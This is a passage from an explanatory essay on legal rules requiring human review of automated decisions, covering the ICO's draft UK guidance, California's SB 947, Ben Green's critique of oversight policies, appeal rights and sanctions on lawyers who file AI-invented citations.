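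This doesn't make the rejections unlawful. The employer can either review every applicant properly or give the rejected ones the legal safeguards. With 600 red applicants, glancing at each application for two seconds takes the manager 20 minutes, while reading each for two minutes takes 20 hours. Many employers will find the safeguards less work, and being open about the automation is more honest than having someone approve 600 rejections without reading the applications.

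The test doesn't cover software that only applies a rule a person has set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts, because the draft guidance doesn't treat that software as making a decision of its own. If Cigna's PxDx operated in Britain, the insurer might argue that it only matches treatment codes against a list. If that argument succeeded, the patient would lose the same money, but the doctors' 1.2 seconds per denial would not matter under these provisions.

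Agents raise a different problem, because they make many small choices before anyone sees a result. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the ICO expects organisations to assess the whole chain of decisions, since human input at one point won't necessarily be meaningful. For example, an agent might collect 200 applications for a flat, discard 197 and ask the landlord to choose among the other three. Even if the landlord studies those three carefully, nobody has reviewed the 197 rejections.

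None of this guidance is final. The consultation on the draft closed in May 2026, but the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still described the guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. Malcolm (2026), in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, promises guidance on agents for spring 2027. The ICO must also write a statutory code, which courts will have to take into account. The code is not expected to take effect before 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. Until it does, a British court could read "meaningful" more leniently than the ICO does.

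### Corroborating a dismissal in California

California's governor signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026. It prohibits employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. According to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, an employer who "primarily relies" on such a system must have a person corroborate the decision. The reviewer can use the data behind the system's output or other evidence, such as personnel files and witness interviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

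A requirement to "corroborate" a decision is more demanding than one to "review" it, because the reviewer has to find support for the decision. She couldn't open and read a personnel file in two seconds, but she might be able to confirm in a few seconds that an attendance log shows six late arrivals, and the law doesn't require her to spend longer.

A reviewer who checks the software's report against the attendance log can still corroborate a false accusation. If a faulty clock recorded an employee as late, the report and the log will agree. An earlier version of the bill would have made this less likely. It required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation" and compile supporting information, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The final law lets the reviewer rely on the data the system used.

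The employee may notice an error the reviewer missed. When the employer announces the decision, it must tell her in writing that it relied primarily on software and that a person corroborated the output. She can then ask for a description of her own data. She knows whether she was late and has good reason to object if the data is wrong, but she may have lost her job by the time she receives the description.

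The law doesn't define "primarily relies", so many employers will probably claim that the software was only one factor. But once someone shows that an employer used such a system for the decision, the employer has to prove that it either didn't primarily rely on the system or met the requirements. Employers therefore have a reason to record what the reviewer looked at. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, and public prosecutors can also sue.

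SB 947 covers less than a bill the governor vetoed in 2025. That bill would have applied to virtually all employment decisions, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. SB 947 doesn't cover hiring, so it wouldn't protect the rejected job applicants in the ICO's example.

### Green's objection

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks rules like these can do harm. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that they generally restricted decisions made solely by software, emphasized that officials could overrule it, or required human involvement to be meaningful.

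He cites research showing that people who work with algorithms can't reliably do what these policies expect of them. They follow bad advice, overrule good advice and often can't tell which is which. He concludes that the policies make it easier to adopt a flawed system, because an agency can answer every objection by pointing to the person who checks its output. That person is also convenient to blame when something goes wrong, although the agency chose the software and set her workload.

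The low catch rates of the radiologists and of Anthropic's testers support much of the first step. Green's claim is strongest for tasks like predicting who will reoffend, where the reviewer has nothing to check the answer against. It is weaker where the reviewer can compare the output with a record or already knows the facts, as the physicians in Seoul did when they removed the invented splint.

The second step is harder to test because nobody can observe which systems an agency would have rejected without a human reviewer. It is at least plausible, since a hospital or welfare office that would never let software decide alone may accept the same software if a member of staff signs each decision.

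Green would let agencies keep human reviewers, but he wants an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. He also wants the public to be able to review that justification and evidence before the system goes into use. In practice, the agency would often have to plant errors and measure how many the reviewers catch. If they caught only 20 percent, the agency would have to change the system or drop it.

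Defenders of human review can reply that, besides catching errors, it makes an identifiable person or office answerable for the decision and lets someone who loses a benefit or a job present facts the software didn't have. A driver whose rating fell because of a single malicious passenger needs somebody with the power to restore her account, even if that person would never have spotted the problem unprompted.

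To contest an automated decision, a person needs to know how it was made. In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-scoring company, that began when a phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month. The court held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how their data was used to make an automated decision.

This is a good argument for a right of appeal, but it doesn't show that routine approval beforehand prevents much harm. Appeals and routine approval also compete for the same staff time. In the 20 hours the manager would need to read 600 rejected applications for two minutes each, they could give each of 60 appeals 20 minutes. Suppose 30 of the 600 rejections are wrong and an error takes five minutes to find on average. Reading all 600 would correct about ten of them. Appeals would correct more only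 if over a third of the wrongly rejected applicants appealed, and Cigna expected 5 percent of its patients to appeal.

An appeal also comes after the decision, so it protects people only if the organisation can still correct the mistake. It can pay a wrongly denied benefit later, but it may not be able to offer a job that someone else has taken.

### Answering for the result

All the rules discussed so far create duties of process, which concern what a reviewer does or is able to do. The rules that courts apply to lawyers who file invented citations come close to a duty of result, which concerns the output that is released.

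Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an American lawyer's formal duty is to check a filing before signing it. The signature certifies that the filing rests on an "inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". A reasonable inquiry includes looking up the cited cases, and a lawyer who looks up an invented case won't find it, so a false citation is nearly conclusive evidence that the lawyer didn't check. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over cases that ChatGPT had made up. The lawyers had also stood by the cases after the other side questioned them.

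The High Court in London took a similar position in June 2025. In one of the two cases before it, 18 of the 45 authorities cited didn't exist. The solicitor had relied on research that his client had done with AI tools. The court held that lawyers must check such research against authoritative sources, whoever did it, and referred the solicitor to his regulator.

Under these rules, the lawyer is responsible for whether the citations are right, so nobody needs to measure how long the review took. Two seconds per citation is enough if they are all correct, but hours spent reading the draft for style don't excuse an invented one. The lawyer can use the quickest check that works, which for a citation is a search in a legal database. By contrast, a California law from the same week as SB 947 regulates the process. *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (Kobie, 2026) reports that it bars lawyers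 from handing core work wholly to AI.

A duty of result works through the threat of punishment, so it doesn't stop any particular error from being released. Lawyers were still filing invented cases two years after *Mata*. Punishment also depends on someone, such as an opposing lawyer, finding the error. Rule 11 imposes no equivalent duty on judges, and the two judges whose rulings contained AI errors had to answer a senator's questions but were not fined.

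The approach is harder to apply when nobody can say for certain what the right output was. A court can check whether a cited case exists, but a lawyer can defend a strained reading of a real case as advocacy. In hiring, the employer and the court may never learn how well a rejected applicant would have done. For those decisions, regulators can examine the process or require employers to plant applications with known scoring errors and count how many the reviewers correct. None of the laws in the table requires such a test.
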